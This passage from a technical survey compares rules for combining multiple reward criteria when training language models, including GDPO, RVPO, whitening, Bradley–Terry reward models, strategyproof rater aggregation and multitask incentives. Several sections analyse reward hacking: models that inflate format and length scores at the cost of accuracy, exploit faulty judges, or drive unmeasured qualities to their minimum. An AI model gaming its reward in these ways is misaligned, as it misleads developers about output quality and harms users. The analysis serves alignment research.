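| One holistic grade (GRPO) | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of criteria (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Average of normalised scores (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Hard minimum of normalised scores | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
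| Average minus variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, RVPO's best score averages 0.254 and GDPO's 0.207. The difference is about three times its standard error. At 3 billion parameters, the best scores are almost equal. The methods differ more clearly in their final scores, because most models get worse late in training, and RVPO models lose less than GDPO models at every size.

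RVPO's lead over the other rules is less certain. At the largest size, its best score is only 0.011 above the hard minimum's and 0.012 above the holistic grade's, while the standard deviation between its own runs is 0.017. The holistic grade comes from a judge that reads the answer and gives one overall mark, without an explicit aggregation rule. It beats the weighted sum and GDPO at 14 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it ends slightly above RVPO. Splitting a judgement into a dozen criteria and averaging the scores can therefore be worse than not splitting it. A judge that sees the whole answer can account for interactions between criteria, but the designer cannot inspect the judge's trade-offs.

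Weights may also explain part of the gap. The rubrics assign each criterion a priority, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional. The main experiments applied these weights before normalising, so the normalisation in GDPO and RVPO cancelled them. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, applying the weights after normalising raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, above the 0.204 RVPO reached in its own comparable run. The same change lowered RVPO's final score to 0.078. One run of each is little evidence, given how much runs vary, but it suggests that weighting the average by priority may help as much as replacing it.

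RVPO is also sensitive to $k$. The main results use a schedule in which $k$ rises from 0.5 to 2 during training. In the single runs used to choose it, this schedule had a final score of 0.204. Starting at 1 gave 0.000, and a constant $k$ of 5 gave the highest peak, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule on the 7-billion-parameter model without separate development data. Its final score averaged only 0.152 over the five seeds, so part of the original 0.204 was probably luck. They applied the schedule unchanged to the other two model sizes, so the results at 14 billion parameters are the fairer test.

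On tool calling, which has only two criteria, GDPO and RVPO score about the same. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9% with both methods, and the larger model averaged 80.7% with GDPO and 80.4% with RVPO. Liu and colleagues' averages cover a different selection of subtasks. The models learned the required format faster with RVPO.

A rule that gives extra weight to the weakest score may favor one that is unreliable. To test this, Montero and colleagues took a criterion on which the 3-billion-parameter model was reliably weak and flipped the judge's verdicts on it with probability one half, which made them pure noise. This raised the criterion's weight from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the hard minimum, and from 1.01 to 1.19 times under RVPO. GDPO gives every criterion an equal share by construction. The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores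 under any of the methods. However, the errors were independent from one answer to the next, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge always makes the same mistake, which the model could learn.

### Correlated criteria

Normalising each criterion separately ignores correlations between them. In the group of A, B and C, helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.93, so they almost always favour the same responses, and together they outweigh harmlessness. In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues argue that GDPO counts such redundant rewards twice. Their method transforms the rewards to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then combines them with a soft minimum or with Nash welfare, the product from the bargaining problem. They report that it improves accuracy on mathematics by 1.5% on average over GDPO, with 1.5 times the token efficiency.

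Olaleye and colleagues explain that whether correlation needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If two criteria measure the same thing, counting both is a mistake, and the designer can merge them. But if honesty and helpfulness each matter in their own right, an answer with more of both is better on two counts, even if the two tend to occur together.

The correction can also turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues study a weighted sum after *whitening*, a transformation that removes correlation while keeping each new component as close as possible to one of the original rewards. For two normalised rewards with weights $a > b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$, the weight that ends up on the second is

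$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit. Squaring and rearranging shows that the less important criterion's weight is negative exactly when $\rho > 2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. For $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.55. Above the threshold, meeting that criterion lowers an answer's combined score, so monotonicity fails even with fixed group statistics. The same can happen when a soft minimum follows the whitening, because its effective weights are usually unequal.

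This happened in one experiment, where they trained a model on school mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on stating the answer in a set format, and gave the format reward only to correct answers. Early in training, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. Correct answers in the wrong format therefore received the largest advantages, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

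On tool calling with three rewards, the whitening method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven seeds, by 3.8% on average. But its accuracy on new prompts was no better, at 0.438 compared with 0.446 for GDPO. With four rewards, it scored about 0.49 on new prompts, while GDPO and plain GRPO both scored about 0.52. The method also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of whitening.

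### Changing the weights during training

Several methods still sum the rewards but adjust the weights during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format and length scores rose to about 94%. When they instead raised the weight of any reward that was lagging, unstable or no longer improving, accuracy reached 60.7%, and the format and length scores reached about 70%.

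The average of the three scores was 75.4 with fixed weights and 66.8 with changing ones, so the fixed-weight model is better by the measure it was trained on. That objective was flawed because it let good format and length scores make up for too many wrong answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, similarly adjust GDPO by multiplying each weight by $(1 - s_i)^\gamma$, where $s_i$ is the batch's average score on criterion $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Apart from the normalisation, minimising a weighted sum of the terms $(1 - s_i)^{\gamma + 1}$ would give the same weights. Their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per setting. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a more general technique that maximises a weighted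 power mean by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

The weights in the methods of Yuan, Wang and their colleagues depend on averages over many answers, so these methods average over outcomes before they combine the criteria. Within a batch, both methods still rank answers by a sum, and a safe answer can make up for a dangerous one. RVPO adjusts its weights for each answer, as a designer needs if every answer has to be acceptable.

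### Using only clear improvements

Yamashita and colleagues avoid choosing a mean. Their method, POLPO, ranks one answer above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. It leaves all other pairs unordered and trains the model to satisfy all the rankings together. Of the axioms in this report, it relies only on monotonicity.

A small programming task shows the possible gain. A program generator had to fill in the rules of a counting game in which multiples of two given numbers produce different words, and each whole number from 1 to 60 served as a check. One version of GRPO rewarded only programs that passed all 60 checks. For pass/fail scores, this reward equals the minimum, the product and the geometric mean of the checks. It gave no signal until the generator produced a perfect program, and this version never reached a 90% success rate in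 512,000 attempts. Training on the average of the checks reached that rate in 7 of 15 runs, and POLPO reached it in all 15, after about 100,000 attempts.

When the two numbers were 3 and 11, the generator trained on the average passed 98.07% of the checks partway through training, but it had a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, the one number in the range that is a multiple of both. A single failure among 60 checks lowers the average very little, even though it makes the program wrong.

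On the short Python problems, POLPO passed all the tests on 44.7% of problems with the smaller model and 67.9% with the larger one, compared with 42.5% and 66.6% for GRPO trained on the average. But POLPO can learn nothing from a group in which no answer clearly improves on another. A, B and C form such a group because each pair trades harmlessness against the other two criteria. A method needs an exchange rate between the criteria to learn from them.

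## Scores that come from people: learned rewards and strategic reports

Many of the scores in the last section came from rubrics and automatic checks. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Raters see two answers to a prompt and say which is better, and the model learns to score each answer so that the scores predict their choices. When raters disagree, fitting the model also aggregates their judgements.

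### What a fitted reward model computes

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers $y$ and $z$ have rewards $r(y)$ and $r(z)$, a rater prefers $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. If $r(y)$ is 0.69 higher than $r(z)$, the odds that the rater prefers $y$ are about two to one. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely.

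Suppose first that every answer can have any reward, and that raters have compared all pairs equally often. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side adds up the shares of raters who prefer $y$ to each other answer, which gives the Borda score of $y$. The right side is, up to a constant, the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer. So an answer has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments in the 1920s.

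Suppose three raters rank the answers from the running example A, C, B, as the arithmetic mean does, and two rank them C, B, A, as the power mean with $p = 0.75$ does. 60% of the raters prefer A to each of the other answers, which gives A a Borda score of 1.2. 40% prefer C to A and all of them prefer C to B, which gives C a score of 1.4. The reward model therefore puts C first, although most raters put A first. Without B, A would win. A would also win if we added three slightly reworded versions of A and raters were evenly split between any two versions, because A's score would rise to 2.7 and C's to 2.6. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the designer then has to define closeness.

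Developers sometimes replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, which changes the winner to A, even though the step seems only to remove noise from the labels.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel, and some rules need that information. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but the first answer has the higher geometric mean. With one comparison per rater, half would choose each answer, which could also happen if every rater were indifferent. A developer with only this data therefore cannot maximise the geometric mean of users' utilities. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some conditions on how people's preferences vary.

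### An answer everyone prefers can score lower

Borda scores never contradict a unanimous preference. But a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the answers, and this can break the guarantee. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each rater's own ranking comes from such a sum too. They proved that the best-fitting reward can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers it. It can also contradict the majority's ranking even when some weighted sum would reproduce that ranking exactly. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss in common use.

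The proof uses six answers, three of them near-copies of the others. A smaller example shows the same failure. Each answer has a level of detail and a level of clarity. Two raters value an answer at three times its detail plus its clarity. A third rater dislikes detail and values an answer at its clarity minus three times its detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted reward |
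|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 3 | 33 | −27 | 0.710 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0.165 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.113 |
| S | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.151 |

All three raters like clarity and prefer S to R, which is identical except that it is less clear. But the reward model's best-fitting weights are 0.082 for detail and −0.038 for clarity, so it penalises clarity and ranks S last.

This happens because the data contain only votes. P and Q each beat R by two votes to one, so fitting the votes favors giving P and Q similar leads over R. The weight on detail can't do this alone, because P has ten more points of detail than R and Q has only two more. Q is also the least clear answer, so a negative weight on clarity raises its reward relative to the others. In the derivative of the loss, Q's comparisons with R and S together contribute 0.65 toward lowering the weight on clarity. The unanimous vote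 for S over R contributes only 0.51 toward raising it, and two other comparisons contribute the remaining 0.14. If each answer could have its own reward, S would finish far ahead of R, with a Borda score of 1.67 against 0.67.

Ge and colleagues also tried fitting the model to majority choices. This respects the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can reproduce it, but they proved that no linear rule based only on majority choices can always respect unanimity. They constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that some weighted sum could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This requires solving a series of small optimisation problems instead of minimising the usual loss.

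### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that reward functions more flexible than a weighted sum can fail in the same way. Unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that deeper networks fail too. Their examples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, from four for polynomials of degree 1 to 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to score every compared answer freely would recover the Borda ranking, so the failure comes from having many more answers than the model can fit separately.

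Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as the voters, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each giving a ranking of the answers. Unanimity then means that an answer better on every criterion gets a higher reward, which is weak Pareto. This application seems more worrying than treating raters as voters, because three criteria often rank two answers the same way, which a thousand raters rarely do. A designer who chose a strictly monotone mean could lose monotonicity when training a reward model to imitate it from comparisons.

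Choosing the comparisons differently can restore unanimity for weighted sums. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, provided at least two raters have different priorities. With such data, for feature weights of a given overall size, a rater's loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the rater's own. If the fitted weights opposed a change that every rater wants, turning them towards that change would reduce their angle to every rater's weights and lower the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

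Both conditions matter, since uniform directions with unequal lengths can still fail. The developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference in features by its length before fitting. In the example, this alone changes the weights to 0.96 for detail and 0.64 for clarity, and S rises above R. But S also rises above Q, even though two of the three raters prefer Q to S. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the ranking can go against the majority in this way even with ideal data, and they doubt that this is a defect. When 51% of raters want one set of weights and 49% want another, following the majority on every pair means ignoring the 49% completely.

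Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given. They allow a separate correction to each answer's weighted-sum reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the example, adding 0.04 to S would restore unanimity. In the worst case, the total correction needed grows with the square of the number of answers. The corrections exist only for answers that raters have compared, so they can't help with new ones.

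Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also looked for feature weights that reverse as few comparisons as possible, and tested the method on real rankings from group discussions in which five people ranked four written statements. Each trial combined 500 discussions, with 768 features for each statement. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences, while their method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. They counted reversals on the same comparisons that they used for fitting, so the figures are weak evidence about new statements. Some of the Bradley–Terry fit's majority reversals would occur even without any limit on the model, because Borda scores can contradict majorities. Borda scores never reverse a unanimous preference, so the 2.24%, though small, is the better measure of the failure that Ge and colleagues found.

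### How much one report can change

So far the raters have been honest, but a rater who knows how the developer combines the reports may do better by exaggerating. Suppose three people's honest scores for one answer are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but the first person reports 0.01. The last two columns show how far the first person can move the result with any report from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Honest result | After reporting 0.01 | Sensitivity at 0.2 | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
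|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.533 | 0.470 | 0.33 | 0.467 | 0.800 |
| Geometric | 0.448 | 0.165 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Harmonic | 0.370 | 0.029 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.730 |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

Sensitivity is the change in the result per unit change in a report. For a power mean it is $w_j (M_p/x_j)^{1-p}$, the same expression that gave the exchange rates. For the arithmetic mean it always equals the weight, here 1/3. For the geometric mean it is $G/(3x_j)$, which rises from 0.75 at a report of 0.2 to 5.5 at 0.01, so the further a rater exaggerates downwards, the more each additional step changes the result. This property stops a high score from hiding a dangerous one, but it also gives every rater something close to a veto. Under the minimum, only the lowest report counts, with a sensitivity of 1. Under the median,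 only the middle report counts, and only until it passes one of its neighbours.

Whether a rater wants to use this influence depends on their goal. Suppose each person wants the combined score to be as close as possible to their own honest score. Under the arithmetic mean, the first person does best by reporting 0, which lowers the result to 0.467. Under the geometric mean, they can report 0.018 and make the result exactly 0.2, their honest score.

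Every quasi-arithmetic mean is vulnerable to strategic reporting. When people disagree, the result is strictly between the lowest and highest honest scores. The person with the lowest score can pull the result towards it by reporting a lower one, unless they are already at the bottom of the scale. Strict monotonicity guarantees that this works, because it makes the result respond to any change in a reported score, whether that change is a real improvement or an exaggeration.

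### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings of the options. They proved that if such a rule accepts every possible combination of rankings and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the options that can win always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, this result depends on allowing every ranking.

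Combined scores can escape it because some rankings of the possible scores are implausible. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 0.2 is unlikely to prefer a combined score of 0.9 to one of 0.5. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has one best value and, on each side of it, likes values less the further away they are. For these preferences the median is strategyproof. A person whose best value is below the median can change the median only by reporting a value above it, which moves the median further from their best value.

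Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a symmetric rule using only each person's reported best value is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when it is the median of the $n$ reports and $n + 1$ fixed numbers. If the result must also stay within the range of the reports, $n - 1$ fixed numbers are enough. Without symmetry, a similar formula assigns a fixed number to each group of people.

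The case of two people shows why no other rule works. Let $\alpha$ be the result when the first person reports 0 and the second reports 1. Now suppose the first person reports some $x$ below $\alpha$ instead of 0. If this raised the result, someone whose best value is $x$ would do better to report 0. If it lowered the result, someone whose best value is 0 would do better to report $x$. So the result stays at $\alpha$. If instead $x$ is above $\alpha$, the result cannot be below $x$, because it must lie between the two reports. If the result were above $x$, a person whose best value is $x$ and who minds overshooting more than undershooting would report 0 to get $\alpha$. So the result is $x$. Repeating the argument for the second person shows that the result is the median of the two reports and $\alpha$.

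The fixed numbers work like votes that the designer casts in advance. With three people and fixed numbers of 0 and 1, the rule is the ordinary median. With two zeros, it is the minimum, so the minimum is also strategyproof. The person with the lowest score already has the result they want, and the others can only lower it.

Strategic behaviour can also turn a mean into one of Moulin's rules. If the honest scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the rule is the arithmetic mean, the reports settle at 0, 0.5 and 1, where nobody can gain by changing their report. The result is 0.5, the median of the honest scores. In general, the arithmetic mean with three people leads to the median of five numbers, the three honest scores plus 1/3 and 2/3. With the geometric mean, the reports in the same example settle at 0.008, 1 and 1, which gives 0.2, the minimum of the honest scores. A designer who adopts the geometric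 mean as a compromise between the average and the minimum may therefore get the minimum if all the raters are strategic.

Moulin's theorem protects a single combined score from strategic reports, but raters often care about which answer wins. Suppose three raters give B scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and give C scores of 0.65, 0.9 and 0.4. The medians are 0.6 for B and 0.65 for C, so C wins. The first rater slightly prefers B and can make it win by reporting 0 for C, which lowers C's median to 0.4. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again when the scores are used to choose among three or more answers and raters may rank those answers in any order.

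### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators who understand the implicit Borda rule can have reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with five raters, C beat A by 1.4 to 1.2. If two of A's three supporters falsely rank C last, C's score falls to 1.0 and A wins.

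*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the objective does not stop raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one answer has features (0.5, 0.5) and another has (0.75, 0). One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each, so it has the larger sum. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the second answer wins, and that rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar example shows that raters can also gain by misreporting when the method maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater. The minimum is strategyproof for one combined score, but not when people report preferences over several features.

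They also state that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, and place no value on any other answer. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but a dictator would pick their own favourite, which has a total value of 1.

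For methods that do not randomise, the bound follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The proof for randomised methods assumes that every strategyproof lottery mixes dictatorships with choices between two fixed answers, but some strategyproof lotteries do not have this form. For example, a developer could pick a rater at random and toss a coin between that rater's two favourite answers. No rater can gain by lying, and the expected total in the example is about 5.5. This lottery would also fail if each rater had several private favourites, so the bound may still hold, but it needs another proof.

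Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the trained model can raise or lower every feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's comparisons alone. It then takes the median weight on each feature across the raters, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

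Because the features are independent, only the sign of each median weight matters, so the raters are in effect voting on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature gains nothing by claiming to want less, and exaggerating does not change the median's sign. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. When the weights are estimated from $n$ comparisons per rater over $d$ features, a rater can gain at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, provided the comparisons cover every behaviour the model might learn. The loss of welfare is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, where the first term comes from using a median instead of a mean and the second from estimation error.

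The first term should disappear as the number of raters grows, but only if the mean and median weights in the population are equal. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, so the method will increase a feature that lowers total welfare, however many raters take part. Ignoring how strongly people feel protects the median from exaggeration, but it also causes the error in this case. The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy, since a language model can't make an answer both much more detailed and much shorter.

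Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study strategyproof methods in which people report their feature weights directly. Every such method in effect offers each person a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on the other people's reports, then gives that person their favourite. One such method holds a separate vote on each pair of answers the model might have to choose between, so the strength of a preference doesn't matter. Another is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A single model that chooses each answer with an appropriate probability can give each person the same expected welfare as this lottery.

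According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, ordinary RLHF becomes a random dictatorship if raters choose without random error, each rater supplies the same share of the labels for every kind of question, and the deployed model picks each answer with its fitted probability. The incentive to lie in the example with A and C exists because the model always picks the answer with the highest reward. Much of the danger therefore comes from how strongly the developer optimises the fitted reward.

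Other methods accept a weaker guarantee or use payments to encourage honesty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) assumes that each group wants its favourite answer to be as probable as possible. Its method gives groups no reason to lie about their favourite and limits what they can gain by lying about the rest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a classic payment scheme that charges each participant for the loss their report causes others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts raters' weights over time and aims to give honest raters more influence or payment in the long run. This requires the same raters to return.

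### Limited knowledge and many raters

A designer might object that real raters know too little to manipulate the result. This is partly right for rankings, because a strategic ranking can backfire. A's supporters gained by placing C last because C was A's main rival. But suppose the other two raters rank the answers B, C, A. If everyone reports honestly, A wins with 1.2 to C's 1.0. If all three supporters wrongly take C for the main rival and place it last, B's score rises to 1.4 and their least favourite answer wins. A rater who is unsure of the other votes may therefore reasonably decide to be honest.

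Raters need much less knowledge to exaggerate when their scores are combined by a mean. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 0.2 only has to guess that the combined score will be well above that, and the risk of pushing it below 0.2 is small when there are many other raters.

Adding raters limits one person's influence more under some rules than others. With 1,000 equally weighted raters scoring from 0 to 1, one report can move an arithmetic mean by at most 0.001. Changing one report from 0.2 to 0.01 lowers a geometric mean by only 0.3%, but changing it to 0 makes the mean zero. A geometric mean therefore needs a positive lower limit on reports, however many people take part. Under the minimum rule, a single low report can set the result in a group of any size.

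Having many raters also gives less protection against a strategic one when most raters have mild preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case in which one strategic rater reduces total welfare almost to zero, however many raters there are. Each of the other $k - 1$ raters reports a preference only $1/(k-1)$ as strong as the maximum allowed, so one report at full strength is as strong as all of theirs combined. A large pool may also leave very few raters on any given question. If a thousand people label a hundred thousand pairs of answers, one or two may decide each comparison on an obscure topic, and those who volunteer for it may be the ones with something to gain.

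## How an optimised agent exploits each rule

Like raters, an agent trained on a combined score can exploit the aggregation rule. Even when the raters are honest, training favours whichever gains are easiest to make, and a score may be easy to raise because it measures the wrong thing. The amount of damage depends partly on the rule.

### Dividing a fixed effort

Suppose an agent divides a total effort $T$ among three equally weighted scores, all starting at zero. A point of helpfulness takes 1 unit of effort, a point of honesty 2 and a point of harmlessness 4. If a criterion takes $c_i$ units per point, putting in $e_i$ units gives a score of $e_i/c_i$. The total $T$ is too small for any score to reach its maximum.

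Under the arithmetic mean, a unit of effort adds 1, 1/2 or 1/4 to the total, depending on which value it goes towards. The agent therefore puts all its effort into helpfulness and scores $(T, 0, 0)$.

Under the geometric mean, the agent maximises $\sum_i \ln e_i - \sum_i \ln c_i$. It cannot change the second sum, and the first is largest when the efforts are equal. So it spends $T/3$ on each criterion, whatever the values of $c_i$, and scores $T/3$, $T/6$ and $T/12$.

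Under the minimum rule, the agent gains nothing by raising one score above the lowest. It therefore makes all three scores equal to some $x$ with $x + 2x + 4x = T$, so each score is $T/7$.

For the other power means with $p < 1$, the agent does best when the exchange rate between any two scores equals the ratio of their $c_i$, the effort needed to raise each score by one unit. Otherwise, it could gain by moving some effort from one score to the other. The effort on each criterion is then proportional to $c_i^{-p/(1-p)}$. The table shows the shares of effort.

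| Rule | Helpfulness (cost 1) | Honesty (cost 2) | Harmlessness (cost 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power mean, $p = 0.75$ | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| Power mean, $p = 0.5$ | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Geometric mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Harmonic mean | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Minimum | 14% | 29% | 57% |

The arithmetic mean leads to a less extreme split of effort when each further point is harder to gain than the last. If a score of $x$ takes effort $c_i x^2$, the shares of effort are 57%, 29% and 14%. The geometric mean and the minimum lead to the same shares as they did when every point took constant effort.

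### When one score is faulty

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the developer's true objective. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a reward increases the reward but makes the outputs worse by the true objective.

Suppose the helpfulness judge rewards length, which does nothing for the user. The agent then wastes the effort shown in the first column of the table, which is all of its effort under the arithmetic mean, a third under the geometric mean and a seventh under the minimum. If the harmlessness judge is faulty instead, perhaps because it reacts to alarming words rather than danger, the agent wastes the effort shown in the last column, which is none under the arithmetic mean and more than half under the minimum.

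The rules differ more as faults become more extreme. As an exploit gets easier, its share of the agent's effort approaches 100% for any $p$ between 0 and 1, and zero for any negative $p$. If a broken judge hardly ever gives credit, its score becomes very hard to raise, and the share instead approaches zero for $p$ between 0 and 1, and 100% for negative $p$. Only the geometric mean keeps the wasted share of effort equal to the faulty criterion's weight in both cases.

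That protection covers errors in a score's unit but not in its zero point. Suppose the harmlessness judge also deducts $T/16$ from every answer. Under the geometric mean, the agent has to put $T/4$ of effort into harmlessness to bring that score back to zero. It then divides the rest equally among the three criteria, so harmlessness takes half the effort instead of a third. Under the minimum, the share for harmlessness rises from 57% to 68%. The corrupted criterion in the RVPO experiments gained weight in a similar way.

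A spurious criterion can make all these rules give the worst output the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and whose scores on a spurious criterion are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on the spurious score, the arithmetic means are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. It also scores highest under the weighted geometric mean (0.49, 0.45 and 0.58) and the minimum (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4). The minimum ranks the best output last, because the better outputs in this example have lower spurious scores. The third output is rare before training, so the combined reward looks informative until training makes that output common.

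### Criteria that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies how employees make the same division of effort between tasks. In its model, pay is a linear function of measured results, so it works like a weighted sum. If the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, the worker will do both of two tasks only if an extra hour on each pays the same. When the employer can't measure one task, an extra hour on it pays nothing, so the employer must also pay nothing extra for the other task to keep the worker doing both.

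In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care over details. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless, and that the contractor will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the effort away from care, so the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If working on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task can help both.

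A developer can also weaken incentives by training for fewer steps or penalising departures from the original model. But these methods preserve an unmeasured quality only if the original model already has it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version for AI objectives that omit some of the attributes people care about. Because resources are limited, improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. If the objective rises strictly with every attribute it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to improve a rewarded one. The argument also applies to the minimum, which the agent can raise by spreading those resources over all the rewarded attributes. So no choice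 of mean protects a criterion that has no score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent must under-invest in any quality its evaluation omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the exact condition under which driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is disastrous. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, true utility eventually falls below any chosen level exactly when, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad.

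Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because attributes may have lower bounds that stop the decline early. Suppose happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ cannot be negative, the feasible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and true utility is $x + y$. An agent that maximises only $x$ ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is lower than at a starting point of (3, 3) but higher than at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, such as any mean of scores between 0 and 1.

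Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Optimising the incomplete objective must then lead to a state worse than the starting one.

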